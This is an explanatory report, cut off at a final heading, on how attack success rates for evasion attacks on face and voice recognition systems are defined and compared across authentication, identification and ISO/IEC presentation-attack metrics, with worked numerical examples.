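# Attack success rate for evasion of biometric classifiers, and how it depends on what the attacker knows

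## What does a biometric classifier decide, and what is an evasion attack?

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people from bodily or behavioural characteristics such as the face, the voice or the ridges of a fingertip. People use it to unlock phones, banks use it to confirm a caller's identity, and police forces use it to search for one fingerprint among millions. A biometric classifier is the part of such a system that turns a new sample into a decision about identity. In most current face and voice systems, the classifier relies on a neural network. Neural networks have a well-documented weakness, which is that a person can make them decide wrongly by altering the input in a carefully chosen way, sometimes too slightly for anyone to notice. An evasion attack is an alteration of this kind made while the system is in use. Researchers measure how well such attacks work by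 the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks counted. To interpret either number, one must know what the system had to decide and what the attacker wanted from it.

### From a face or a voice to a score

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes three phases of a voice system. Face systems have the same phases. During training, a network learns from a large collection of recordings which features tell speakers apart. The people recorded need not be users of the system. During enrolment, each user supplies a few samples, and the system stores a reference made from them. The references of all enrolled users form the gallery. During recognition, the system compares a new sample with one or more of those references.

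Evasion concerns the recognition phase, which for a face begins when a camera captures an image, called the sample. A detector then finds the face in the image and draws a box around it. Next, alignment software locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotates and scales the picture until they sit in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites results for FaceNet, a widely used face network, on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of 13,233 photographs. Alignment raised FaceNet's accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two thirds of its errors.

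The network then converts the aligned face into a feature vector, or embedding, which is typically a list of a few hundred numbers. The network is trained so that two pictures of the same person give vectors close together and pictures of different people give vectors far apart. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary* (2022), the international standard for biometric terms, uses "template" for a set of features stored for later comparison, but not for a stored photograph.

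To compare a new vector *a* with a stored vector *b*, many systems compute the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Other systems measure the distance between the two vectors, so a lower number means a closer resemblance and every inequality below is reversed. Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold and declares a match if the score is at or above it. As ISO/IEC put it in a note on confirmed identity claims, "Confirmation does not determine truth"; a match shows only that the score met the threshold.

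### Three decisions from the same score

Let *s(x, i)* be the similarity between a new sample *x* and the reference of enrolled person *i*, *G* the gallery, and *θ* the threshold. Three tasks use these quantities differently.

In authentication, also called verification or one-to-one comparison, a person claims an identity *c* and the system accepts or rejects the claim:

$$D(x)=\begin{cases}\text{accept} & \text{if } s(x,c)\ge\theta\\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

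In closed-set identification nobody claims anything, and the system always names the enrolled person with the highest score:

$$D(x)=\arg\max_{i\in G}\,s(x,i)$$

In open-set identification the system looks for the same highest score but may also answer that the sample matches nobody:

$$D(x)=\begin{cases}\arg\max_{i\in G}\,s(x,i) & \text{if } \max_{i\in G}\,s(x,i)\ge\theta\\ \text{no match} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

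Suppose the gallery holds Ana, Ben and Carla, a new sample scores 0.55, 0.64 and 0.31 against them, and the threshold is 0.60. The system rejects a claim to be Ana and accepts a claim to be Ben, and both kinds of identification return Ben. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.70, authentication rejects all three claims and open-set identification finds no match, but closed-set identification still returns Ben. Kamel and colleagues regard closed-set systems as uniquely vulnerable because they match even an outsider's voice to someone in the gallery.

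*Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, treats authentication and closed-set identification as special cases of the open-set rule. The rule gives authentication when the gallery contains only one person, and closed-set identification when the option to reject is removed.

Research communities use different names for these tasks, and two of the differences can mislead. ISO/IEC deprecate "authentication" as a synonym for verification, but papers on voice attacks use it freely. "Open-set" is more misleading. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing the robustness of face recognition, calls a system open-set when the people in the test were absent from the network's *training* data. Its open-set experiments are one-to-one comparisons with a threshold, which this report calls authentication, so a reader who relied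 on the label would compare the results with those of the wrong studies.

### False matches, false non-matches and the threshold

Even with no attacker about, a system makes two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that it wrongly declares a non-match. Both depend on the threshold, and a small invented test makes the dependence plain. Ten comparisons of a person with his or her own reference give these scores:

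0.45, 0.58, 0.63, 0.69, 0.74, 0.78, 0.81, 0.85, 0.88, 0.93

Ten comparisons between different people give these:

0.08, 0.15, 0.21, 0.27, 0.33, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.61, 0.66

| Threshold | False matches | FMR | False non-matches | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

A higher threshold rejects more strangers but also more rightful users. No threshold removes both errors, because the two groups of scores overlap, and only a better network or better samples can separate them. At 0.60 both error rates are 20%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate. It is convenient for ranking systems, but operators rarely run a system at that point. A bank or a border agency usually fixes a low FMR first and accepts whatever FNMR results. Tong and colleagues did the same in their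 one-to-one tests, using a threshold that corresponded to a false acceptance rate of 0.001. Ten comparisons are too few to establish a rate that low, because a false match then occurs on average only once in a thousand comparisons between different people.

Identification needs its own error rates, because each search involves many comparisons. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not enrolled that return somebody. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right person. Both rates depend on the number of enrolled people, N, and the threshold, T, and FNIR also depends on the number of candidates examined, R. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), an evaluation of face recognition algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore writes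 them as FPIR(N, T) and FNIR(N, R, T).

The size of the gallery matters a great deal. If comparisons were independent of one another, a stranger's chance of matching at least one of N people would be

$$1-(1-\text{FMR})^{N}$$

With an FMR of 0.001, that is about 10% for a gallery of 100 people and 63% for a gallery of 1,000. The formula is only a rough guide because real comparisons are not independent, but it shows why large searches need much stricter thresholds than a phone does. In a NIST fingerprint test described in Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*, the vendor Idemia Public Security reached an FNIR of 0.0003 at an FPIR of 0.001 or lower, against 1.6 million images. By the same arithmetic, that requires an FMR on the order of one in a billion.

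Many papers write "false acceptance rate" when they mean FMR. Strictly, the false acceptance rate counts whole transactions, while FMR counts comparisons, and a false match can even cause a false rejection. Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming* gives the example of a person who truthfully claims never to have registered in a database. If the system finds a false match, it rejects an honest applicant.

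None of these rates describes an attack, because the people being compared were not trying to look or sound like anyone else. Testers used to call comparisons between different people "impostor trials", but ISO/IEC now caution that such trials do not accurately model how a system behaves when real impostors are present.

### What makes an attack an evasion attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks first by the stage at which the attacker intervenes. An evasion attack happens after training. The attacker modifies an input to change the model's prediction, without changing the model. The modified input is called an adversarial example, and the modification is called a perturbation. In a biometric system, the attacker changes only the new sample and leaves the gallery intact as well.

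Poisoning targets those other parts. An attacker may add doctored samples to the training data or tamper with the enrolled data. Someone who replaces a victim's template with his own can then log in as the victim with his unaltered face, because the system correctly compares it with a corrupted reference. Backdoor attacks have features of both evasion and poisoning, since the attacker plants a pattern during training and shows it to the system later. Vassilev and colleagues class them with poisoning.

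Stealing templates breaches confidentiality but does not by itself change any of the classifier's decisions. The thief learns something about the victim's face or voice and may later use it to prepare an evasion attack, but the success rates of the theft and the evasion would measure different things.

The word "evasion" has two meanings. In machine learning it covers any attack on the input at the time of use, whatever the attacker's goal. In biometrics it often means escaping recognition. Surveys use both senses. Kilany and Mahfouz contrast evasion with poisoning, while Kamel and colleagues contrast "generalized evasion" with impersonation when they describe attacks that also target spoof detectors. Passing as somebody else is therefore evasion in the first sense but the opposite in the second. The broader first sense, with separate names for the attacker's goals, is more useful for comparing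 success rates.

Those goals are impersonation and dodging. An impersonator wants the system to recognise him as someone else, either a chosen victim (a targeted attack) or anyone enrolled (an untargeted one). This distinction disappears in authentication, which compares the sample with only one reference. A dodger, such as a person on a watchlist, wants the system not to recognise him. ISO/IEC call someone who tries to avoid a match with his own reference a "subversive concealer", and someone who simply keeps out of the camera's view an "avoider". An avoider leaves no sample to alter.

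Where a threshold applies, an impersonator must raise his similarity to someone else's reference until it reaches *θ*, while a dodger must lower his similarity to his own reference until it falls below *θ*. A stricter threshold therefore makes impersonation harder and dodging easier, just as it lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. Changing only the threshold can make the same system look robust against impersonation and weak against dodging.

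Papers do not use these labels consistently either. Tong and colleagues use "non-targeted" to mean dodging, which is an attempt to hide, whereas Chen and colleagues use "untargeted" for an attempt to break in by passing as any enrolled speaker. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation" and define it in two ways, once as avoiding verification and once as being matched with a different identity. If an open-set system matches a dodger with nobody, the attack succeeds under the first definition but fails under the second, so any success rate has to be reported with its exact success condition.

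Attacks also differ in where the alteration happens. In a digital attack, the attacker edits the image file or audio signal and submits it directly. In a physical attack, the attacker changes what the sensor records, for instance by wearing spectacle frames with a printed pattern or playing a doctored recording through a loudspeaker. Physical attacks are harder because lighting, camera angle, room echo and the microphone all distort a carefully computed pattern. Many face studies simulate physical attacks by digitally adding frames, stickers or a mask to the photograph, in a form that someone could print and wear. Tong and colleagues call these attacks "physically realizable" and argue that robustness to them is a lower bound on robustness to the physical version, because the simulated attack faces fewer constraints. A success rate from such a simulation is therefore better read as an upper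 bound on the printed object's success rate than as a forecast of it.

The success rate also depends on what the attacker knows about the system, and studies of evasion fall into three settings. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the target model's architecture and weights and can compute on it directly. In the black-box transfer setting, the attacker has no access to the target's internals or outputs, and prepares the attack on a surrogate, a substitute model that the attacker can inspect. In the oracle-only setting, which many papers also call black-box, the attacker can submit inputs to the target and see its scores or only its decisions, but not its internals.

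## What counts as a success in authentication and in identification?

An attack succeeds when the system gives the answer that the attacker wanted. Turning that into a rate takes only an average. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a software library for testing face recognition, compute the attack success rate over *n* attempts in essentially this way:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\text{attempt }k\text{ succeeds}]$$

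The bracket equals 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The condition inside it depends on the task, because the same altered sample can succeed in one task and fail in another. In the conditions below, *x′* is the altered sample, *a* is the attacker and *t* is the person the attacker wants to impersonate. The similarity *s*, the gallery *G* and the threshold *θ* keep their earlier meanings.

### Authentication

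An impersonator claims to be *t* and succeeds if the altered sample reaches the threshold against *t*'s reference:

$$s(x',t)\ge\theta$$

A dodger succeeds if the altered sample stays below the threshold against his own reference:

$$s(x',a)<\theta$$

A person may want a system to reject their own true identity. The testing standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023) gives the example of someone being forced to unlock a device. *AS2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a later study by some of the researchers behind *Who is Real Bob?*, adds a hostile use, in which an attacker locks out the rightful user by making the system reject that user's voice. Much of the research on dodging concerns a third case, photographs that people post online and that a stranger's software may later compare with other pictures of them.

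The two conditions involve different references, so a sample can meet one without meeting the other. If a face halfway between two people scores above the threshold against both, the impersonation succeeds and the dodging fails. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026), a study of software that alters photographs to protect people from face recognition, cites earlier evidence that successful impersonation does not guarantee successful dodging.

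A stricter threshold hinders an impersonator and helps a dodger. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a comparison of methods for disguising faces in photographs, counts a success when a recognition system fails to verify the disguised picture as its own original. One method, TI-DIM, succeeded on 85.9% of faces when the threshold was set for a false acceptance rate of 1%, on 93.5% at 0.1% and on 97.1% at 0.01%. Only the threshold changed between these tests. PGD, a weak method, rose only from 7.8% to 8.1%, presumably because few of its scores lay near any of the thresholds.

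A threshold whose actual error rate differs from its stated one therefore distorts the two success rates in opposite directions. Parlayıcı and colleagues found this problem in research on photo protection, where many papers reuse the same thresholds. These thresholds are meant to give a false acceptance rate of about 1%, and they do when the network receives an aligned, cropped face, but the rate is between 2.3% and 5.4% when it receives the whole photograph. The thresholds are too low for such images, so the measured success rate is too high for impersonation and too low for dodging.

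Authentication, as noted earlier, has no separate untargeted impersonation, because "anyone enrolled" and "the chosen victim" are the same person. In symbols, if *G* contains only *t*, then

$$\max_{i\in G}s(x',i)=s(x',t)$$

and the two success conditions coincide. Chen and colleagues allowed for this when they counted the scenarios for their voice attack, FAKEBOB. Two attack types, two gender pairings, two channels, three tasks and two kinds of system output make 48 combinations. Eight of them would have counted the same authentication attack twice, which left 40.

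An attacker may try one altered voice against many customers' accounts until one opens, but each try is still a separate authentication against a single reference. If a study counts the whole series as one success, it is in effect measuring whether the voice's highest score across the accounts tried reaches the threshold, which is a success condition for identification.

### Closed-set identification

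With no threshold to reach, a targeted impersonation succeeds when the target outscores everyone else:

$$s(x',t)>\max_{i\in G,\;i\ne t}s(x',i)$$

A score of 0.20 is enough if all the others are lower. Equally, a score of 0.90 fails if somebody else has 0.91.

For an enrolled attacker, an untargeted attack succeeds when any other person outscores him:

$$\max_{i\in G,\;i\ne a}s(x',i)>s(x',a)$$

This is also the condition for dodging, because the system must name someone, and a person who avoids his own name receives another's. An outsider has no reference in the gallery and receives somebody's name whatever he does. *AS2T* leaves dodging by outsiders out of its list of attacks, since an unaltered voice would already "succeed" every time.

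### Open-set identification

Here a targeted impersonator must clear two hurdles at once:

$$s(x',t)\ge\theta\quad\text{and}\quad s(x',t)>\max_{i\in G,\;i\ne t}s(x',i)$$

The left-hand condition is for authentication and the right-hand condition is for closed-set identification. Targeted success in open-set identification requires both, so for the same samples, gallery and threshold, its rate cannot exceed the rate in either of the other two tasks. It can be far lower than both if different samples meet the two conditions.

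For untargeted attacks, the condition depends on whether the attacker is in the gallery. An outsider who wants to pass as any enrolled person needs only one score to reach the threshold:

$$\max_{i\in G}s(x',i)\ge\theta$$

An enrolled attacker could meet that condition by being recognised as himself. To pass as someone else, he needs another person's score to reach the threshold and to exceed his own:

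$$\max_{i\in G,\;i\ne a}s(x',i)\ge\theta\quad\text{and}\quad\max_{i\in G,\;i\ne a}s(x',i)>s(x',a)$$

If he merely wants to dodge, either of two outcomes will do. His own score can fall below the threshold, or someone else's can overtake it:

$$s(x',a)<\theta\quad\text{or}\quad s(x',a)<\max_{i\in G,\;i\ne a}s(x',i)$$

A more cautious dodger wants the search to return nobody at all, which requires every score to be below the threshold:

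$$\max_{i\in G}s(x',i)<\theta$$

The more cautious definition of success matters when the system checks faces or voices against a watchlist, because a wanted person who is mistaken for another wanted person is still flagged to the police. *AS2T* counts an attack as successful only if the system names someone outside the group under suspicion.

According to *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026), open-set face identification has no standard vocabulary or test protocol. In its evaluations, NIST distinguishes "mated" searches, for people with a reference in the gallery, from "non-mated" searches, for people without one. An attack study needs to make the same distinction. If its terminology doesn't make this clear, readers can check where the attackers' original samples came from.

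Some studies relax the condition further by giving the attacker several tries. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) deals with artificial faces that each match many people. In its extension to identification, the attacker succeeds if any of *Q* submitted faces matches any of *N* enrolled people. A success rate defined this way applies to the whole set of tries, not to a single face.

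### Two meanings of "untargeted success" in one study

*Who is Real Bob?* shows how easily a label can conceal a change of condition. Chen and colleagues report three success rates:

| Rate | Altered voices that count as successes |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | The system recognises them as the target speaker |
| Untargeted success rate (UTR), closed-set | The system does not recognise them as the source speaker |
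| Untargeted success rate (UTR), open-set | The system does not reject them |

The source speaker is the person who uttered the original recording. In the closed-set experiments, the source speakers were among the five people in the gallery, and an attack succeeded if it stopped the system from naming the source speaker, so the UTR is a dodging rate. In the open-set experiments, the source speakers were outsiders whom the system would normally reject. An attack succeeded if the system named anyone in the gallery, so the UTR there is an impersonation rate.

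Each definition suits only its own experiment. Applying the closed-set definition to outsiders would make every unmodified recording a successful attack, because the system cannot name a person it does not know. A system that recognised every enrolled speaker perfectly would show an attack success rate of 100% if the open-set definition were applied to those speakers.

*AS2T* extended the scheme to enrolled attackers in open-set identification. An enrolled attacker's untargeted attack succeeds if the system rejects the voice *or* names another speaker. A rejection therefore counts as a failure in the earlier study's open-set rate but can count as a success in the later one. *AS2T* treats enrolled and unenrolled attackers separately. Its table lists ten meaningful combinations of task, attacker and target: five for open-set identification, three for closed-set identification and two for authentication.

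### Five samples, seven success rates

Suppose the gallery holds A, B and C, and the threshold is 0.50. A submits five altered samples, all aimed at B. The table gives the scores and the decision in each task.

| Sample | Score against A | Score against B | Score against C | Authentication as B | Closed-set identification | Open-set identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.20 | accept | B | B |
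| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | reject | B | no match |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.10 | accept | A | A |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.61 | accept | C | C |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | reject | A | A |

Applying the conditions gives the following rates:

| Success condition | Successful samples | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication accepts the sample as B | 1, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Closed-set identification names B | 1, 2 | 40% |
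| Open-set identification names B | 1 | 20% |
| Open-set identification names anyone except A | 1, 4 | 40% |
| Dodging: the system does not recognise A | 1, 2, 4 | 60% |
| Open-set identification matches nobody | 2 | 20% |
| Open-set identification does not reject the sample | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 80% |

Sample 2 resembles B only slightly, but it resembles A and C even less, so it succeeds only in a closed set. Sample 3 has enough of B's features to pass authentication as B, but it also keeps A's. Sample 4 has become more like C, a bystander. This doesn't matter to an attacker who has claimed to be B, since authentication doesn't use C's reference, but it makes a targeted attack fail in either kind of identification.

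The dodging rate is 60% in all three tasks only by coincidence. A sample scoring 0.55, 0.62 and 0.20 would dodge both kinds of identification, which would name B, but A would still pass authentication as himself. The highest figure in the table, 80%, comes from applying Chen and colleagues' open-set UTR to an attacker it was not meant to cover. Two of the four "successes" in that figure are samples the system correctly recognised as A.

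*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) shows the same gap between task and condition. It concerns re-identification, in which a system looks for the same person across different images, but it counts an attack as successful when the altered face's similarity to the target exceeds a threshold, which is the condition for authentication. On that measure, the attack succeeded 54% of the time against a ResNet50 network and 27% against FaceNet. Under FaceNet, faces with the adversarial patch averaged 48% similarity to the target and 69% to their true owner. These averages do not settle individual cases, but they suggest that a search of a gallery containing the attacker would often have returned the attacker first. The 27% therefore does not measure how often a search would name the victim.

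The length of the candidate list also changes the result. *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* (2020), another study of photo protection, uses two success rates for searches that return the *N* most similar images. In Rank-N-T, a targeted attack succeeds if at least one of those images shows the target. In Rank-N-UT, an untargeted attack succeeds if none of them shows the true person. At *N* = 1, these are the closed-set conditions given above, and the rates for the five samples are 40% and 60%. At *N* = 2, B is among the top two for every sample, so the targeted rate rises to 100%. A is missing only for sample 4, so the untargeted rate falls to 20%. A longer list makes impersonation easier and dodging harder because it contains more names.

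### The rates in ISO/IEC 30107-3

Standards bodies have their own rates for these outcomes. ISO/IEC 30107-3 deals with presentation attacks, in which someone presents a mask, a printed photograph, a recording or an altered body part to the sensor in order to interfere with the system. The standard excludes every attack elsewhere, so editing an image file and submitting it directly falls outside its scope. Impersonators are "impostors" in its vocabulary and dodgers are "concealers". In shortened form, ISO's four rates are as follows:

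| Rate | System | Attack presentations that count |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Verification | The system accepts the impostor |
| Concealer attack presentation reject rate (CAPRR) | Verification | The system rejects the concealer |
| Impostor attack presentation identification rate (IAPIR) | Identification | The system returns the target or, depending on the use, returns at least one person |
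| Concealer attack presentation non-identification rate (CAPNIR) | Identification | The system does not return the concealer or, depending on the use, returns nobody |

If we consider only the comparison, IAPAR corresponds to impersonation in authentication and CAPRR to dodging. But a tester computes all four rates for the full system, which may also include a spoof detector and an image-quality check. An impostor must get past every part, so a mask that matches the victim perfectly does not raise IAPAR if the spoof detector stops it.

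If a spoof detector recognises a concealer's mask and the system rejects the transaction, the rejection still counts towards CAPRR, even though the detection may alert a guard. CAPRR alone therefore does not distinguish a concealer who passed unrecognised from one whom the system caught in a mask. According to the full English text of the standard in the CSN Terminology database (*ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3*, 2024), a concealer wants both a high CAPRR and a high rate of attacks that the detector classifies as genuine.

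Research papers and the standard also differ in how they treat a sample in which the system finds no usable face. Parlayıcı and colleagues count it as successful dodging, because a system that cannot find a face cannot match it. That is reasonable for a photograph on the internet. At a border gate, however, a failure to acquire a sample can, according to the standard, lead to another attempt or to special handling, and the attacker wants to avoid both.

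Each rate covers one "species" of attack instrument, a class of objects made by the same method, such as silicone fingers from one recipe. Testers must not pool results across species, because a combined rate could hide one type of mask that always works among nine that never do. An attack success rate in a machine-learning paper is similarly limited to one attack method with one set of parameters.

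The choice between IAPIR and CAPNIR depends on the purpose of the search. *Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch, 2024), a set of slides by the convenor of the ISO/IEC working group responsible for the standard, links impostors with access systems and concealers with watchlists. The standard requires IAPIR for positive identification, where the attacker wants a match, as at a door that opens for anyone on a staff list. It requires CAPNIR for negative identification, where the attacker wants to avoid a match, as at a stadium that searches for banned supporters. For verification, testers report IAPAR, CAPRR or both, depending on which attackers they include.

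### How the rule for returning candidates changes IAPIR

IAPIR is based on the people a system returns, so it depends on how many people the system may return and when. The standard describes systems that return candidates above a threshold, possibly none, and systems that return the strongest candidate however low the score. A system can also combine the two rules and return only the strongest candidate, and only if its score reaches the threshold, as in the open-set identification described above.

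There is one complication in applying this to the five samples. For a full-system test of impostor attacks, the standard forbids presentations in which the person presenting the instrument is also enrolled, because the system might recognise his own features beneath the disguise. A therefore has to leave the gallery, and only B and C remain. The scores then give these values of IAPIR:

| Rule for returning candidates | B is among those returned | At least one person is returned |
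|---|---|---|
| Everyone at or above 0.50 | 60% | 60% |
| The strongest candidate, if at or above 0.50 | 40% | 60% |
| The strongest candidate, whatever the score | 80% | 100% |

The figures range from 40% to 100%, although the samples and the network are the same throughout. Under the bottom rule, sample 5 counts as a successful impersonation of B even though its score for B is only 0.20, because its score for C is lower. If A had stayed in the gallery, the figures in the middle column would have been 60%, 20% and 40%. The last two are the open-set and closed-set rates from the earlier example.

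Which column to use depends on how the system uses a match. If every employee may enter the building, any returned name opens the door, and the right-hand column gives the impostor's success rate. If only B may enter the laboratory, the middle column gives it. If a guard looks at the whole list before deciding, neither column measures how often the attacker gets in.

Concealers must remain enrolled during a test, since otherwise they would have no stored reference to avoid matching. If A is back in the gallery and the system returns everyone who scores at or above 0.50, CAPNIR for the five samples is 60% when success means that A is not returned, and 20% when it means that nobody is returned. The second definition fits block-lists, where, as ISO notes, the concealer may want to avoid any attention from a human operator. It also agrees with the standard's description of a good artefact for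 concealment, whose features should match no stored reference.

The return rule also affects whether a concealer succeeds. Suppose another altered sample from A scores 0.45 against A, 0.30 against B and 0.20 against C. A system with a threshold of 0.50 returns nobody, so A escapes. A system that always returns its strongest candidate returns A, who can escape only by lowering his score below someone else's. For this reason, according to the standard, such systems miss a person only after a greater departure from normal presentation.

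### What RIAPAR adds

An operator can drive IAPAR to zero by setting the threshold so high that hardly anyone gets in. The 2023 edition of the standard introduced a rate that exposes this manoeuvre, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate:

$$\text{RIAPAR}(\theta)=\text{IAPAR}(\theta)+\text{FRR}(\theta)$$

FRR is the false reject rate, the share of legitimate users' transactions that the system rejects. In the standard's illustration, a very strict threshold gives an IAPAR of 0% and an FRR of 65%, so RIAPAR, their sum, is 65%. A looser threshold gives an IAPAR of 41% and an FRR of 1%. The system then admits many more attackers, but RIAPAR improves to 42% because the FRR falls by more than the IAPAR rises. In a second illustration, a well-chosen threshold gives an IAPAR of 3% and an FRR of 4%, for a RIAPAR of 7%.

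The sum treats a percentage point of admitted attackers and a percentage point of rejected users as equally bad, which few operators would agree with. The five samples, with A claiming to be B, can be combined with the false non-match rates of 10%, 20% and 40% from the invented test in the previous section if each comparison is treated as a whole transaction. At thresholds of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, IAPAR is 60%, 20% and 0%, and RIAPAR is 70%, 40% and 40%. RIAPAR is the same at the last two thresholds, but 0.60 admits a fifth of the attacks, while 0.70 admits none and rejects two in five rightful users. A bank might well prefer 0.70 and a gym 0.60. RIAPAR helps show when a low IAPAR comes with many rejected users, but a report should still give the two components separately.

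### The Ghost Attack and its "evasion success rate"

*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, October 2026) uses a rate of its own alongside the standard ones. Fitzsimmons and Czajka adapted Pepper's Ghost, a stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden figure into the audience's view. Their version reflected one person's face over another's in front of a camera. They used portraits on a laptop screen instead of live volunteers. They recorded 100 identities at various projection strengths, took 8,482 frames from the videos and submitted them to five face recognition networks.

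A frame could match the person in the portrait, the person in the projection, or a third person. The paper reports an "evasion success rate" (ESR) and a rate it labels IAPAR. The results below are for thresholds with an FMR of 5%, and FNMR is measured on portraits without an attack.

| Network | ESR | "IAPAR" per frame | Matches to the projected person | Matches to a third person | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
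| MagFace | 44.61% | 0.55% | 0.47% | 0.08% | 14.81% |
| AdaFace | 35.06% | 8.35% | 8.35% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| buffalo_l | 34.56% | 9.30% | 9.30% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-Face | 42.83% | 26.70% | 6.07% | 20.35% | 0.00% |
| ArcFace | 43.14% | 32.75% | 6.73% | 25.34% | 0.00% |

MagFace is the most vulnerable of the five networks by ESR but the least vulnerable, by a wide margin, by acceptance rate, because ESR depends on a frame's nearest match and ignores the threshold. Fitzsimmons and Czajka describe ESR in several ways that do not quite agree: as the frequency with which the nearest match is "correct", as the share of frames that evade detection and gain acceptance, and as the success of an untargeted attack that moves a face to a different identity. The most coherent reading is that ESR measures closed-set success for an enrolled attacker, meaning that someone else has become the nearest match.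 For MagFace, that happened in nearly half the frames, but the new nearest match was hardly ever close enough for acceptance, so an open-set system would have returned "no match" for most of those frames.

The effect of the threshold confirms this. Tightening the FMR from 5% to 1% cut ArcFace's acceptance rate from 32.75% to 13.67% but left its ESR at 43.14%. An operator who tracked only ESR would conclude that a stricter threshold has no effect on the attack.

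ISO's IAPAR concerns verification, where the system compares the impostor with one claimed person. The figures in the paper's IAPAR column, however, are close to the sum of matches to the projected person and matches to third persons. For ArcFace, about four fifths of these matches were to third persons, which would not help an attacker claiming to be the projected person. That attacker succeeded in 6.73% of frames. The published 32.75% is closer to an IAPIR of the "at least one person" kind, excluding frames that the network still matched to the person in the portrait.

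The figures also don't describe a full system. Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested three spoof detectors separately, and at high projection strengths these accepted between 79.80% and 96.27% of the attack frames as genuine. An IAPAR would count only the presentations that got past both the detector and the comparison. The rate also depends on the unit of counting. When a whole video counts as a success if the network accepted at least one frame, the rate is 99% for ArcFace and 9% for MagFace.

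MagFace also illustrates the purpose of RIAPAR. It accepted almost no attacks, but it failed to match 14.81% of the portraits when there was no attack. Adding that FNMR, in place of FRR, to the paper's own "IAPAR" gives 15.36% for MagFace, 8.35% for AdaFace and 9.30% for buffalo_l, so the network that looked safest ranks third. This ranking is tentative, because 4 failures in 27 comparisons would give exactly 14.81%, so the rate may be based on very few portraits.

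## How often does an attacker who knows nothing succeed?

Every recognition system sometimes matches two different people, so an attacker who changes nothing about his face or voice will occasionally succeed. An attack success rate is informative only to the extent that it exceeds the rate of these chance matches.

### Unaltered samples

Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *ADV-TGD*, present a method that uses an image generator to make one person's photograph match another person. Alongside the attack results, they report a "clean" success rate, which is the share of photographs that matched the target before anyone altered them. They used four face networks and two collections of photographs, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ:

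| Network | FFHQ | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 3.20% | 2.10% |
| IRSE50 | 2.20% | 5.61% |
| FaceNet | 2.10% | 0.80% |
| MobileFace | 4.90% | 13.60% |

These rates are above zero because Ahmadieh and Karimian set each network's threshold to give a false acceptance rate of 1%, so about one unaltered face in a hundred should match. With a threshold set for 0.1%, about one in a thousand would match.

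Seven of the eight rates are nevertheless above 1%. One possible reason is the small number of targets. Each collection supplied 1,000 source faces but only five targets, with 200 sources assigned to each, so a single target who resembles many people can raise the average a lot. If 120 of one target's 200 sources matched, that target alone would add 12 percentage points to the average. The threshold may also not suit the images, the problem Parlayıcı and colleagues found in research on photo protection. The published rates do not show which explanation is right. One of them, 5.61%, cannot come from exactly 1,000 pairs, so at least that test must have used a different number.

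The clean rate matters most for weak attacks. Suppose an attack on CelebA-HQ photographs succeeds 15% of the time. Against FaceNet, that is almost 19 times the clean rate, but against MobileFace it is barely above it. If *b* is the clean rate and every face that matched before the attack still matches afterwards, the attack's success rate on the remaining faces is

$$\frac{\text{ASR}-b}{1-b}$$

This gives 14.3% for FaceNet and 1.6% for MobileFace. The correction is small for a strong attack. *ADV-TGD* averages 85.90%, compared with a clean average of 4.31%, so chance matches could account for at most about one in twenty of its successes.

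The right baseline depends on the task and the attacker's goal. For a gallery of *N* people, unaltered samples "succeed" at these rates:

| Task and goal | Success rate without an attack |
|---|---|
| Authentication, impersonation | FMR |
| Authentication, dodging | FNMR |
| Closed-set identification, outsider posing as a chosen person | 1/*N*, averaged over all possible targets |
| Closed-set identification, outsider posing as anyone enrolled | 100% |
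| Open-set identification, outsider posing as anyone enrolled | FPIR |
| Open-set identification, enrolled person dodging | FNIR, counting only the strongest candidate |

A closed-set system always matches a voice to someone in its gallery, so an outsider's unaltered voice has, on average, a 20% chance of being identified as a target picked at random from a gallery of five. Adjusting a threshold doesn't change either of the two closed-set baselines.

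### More people and more tries

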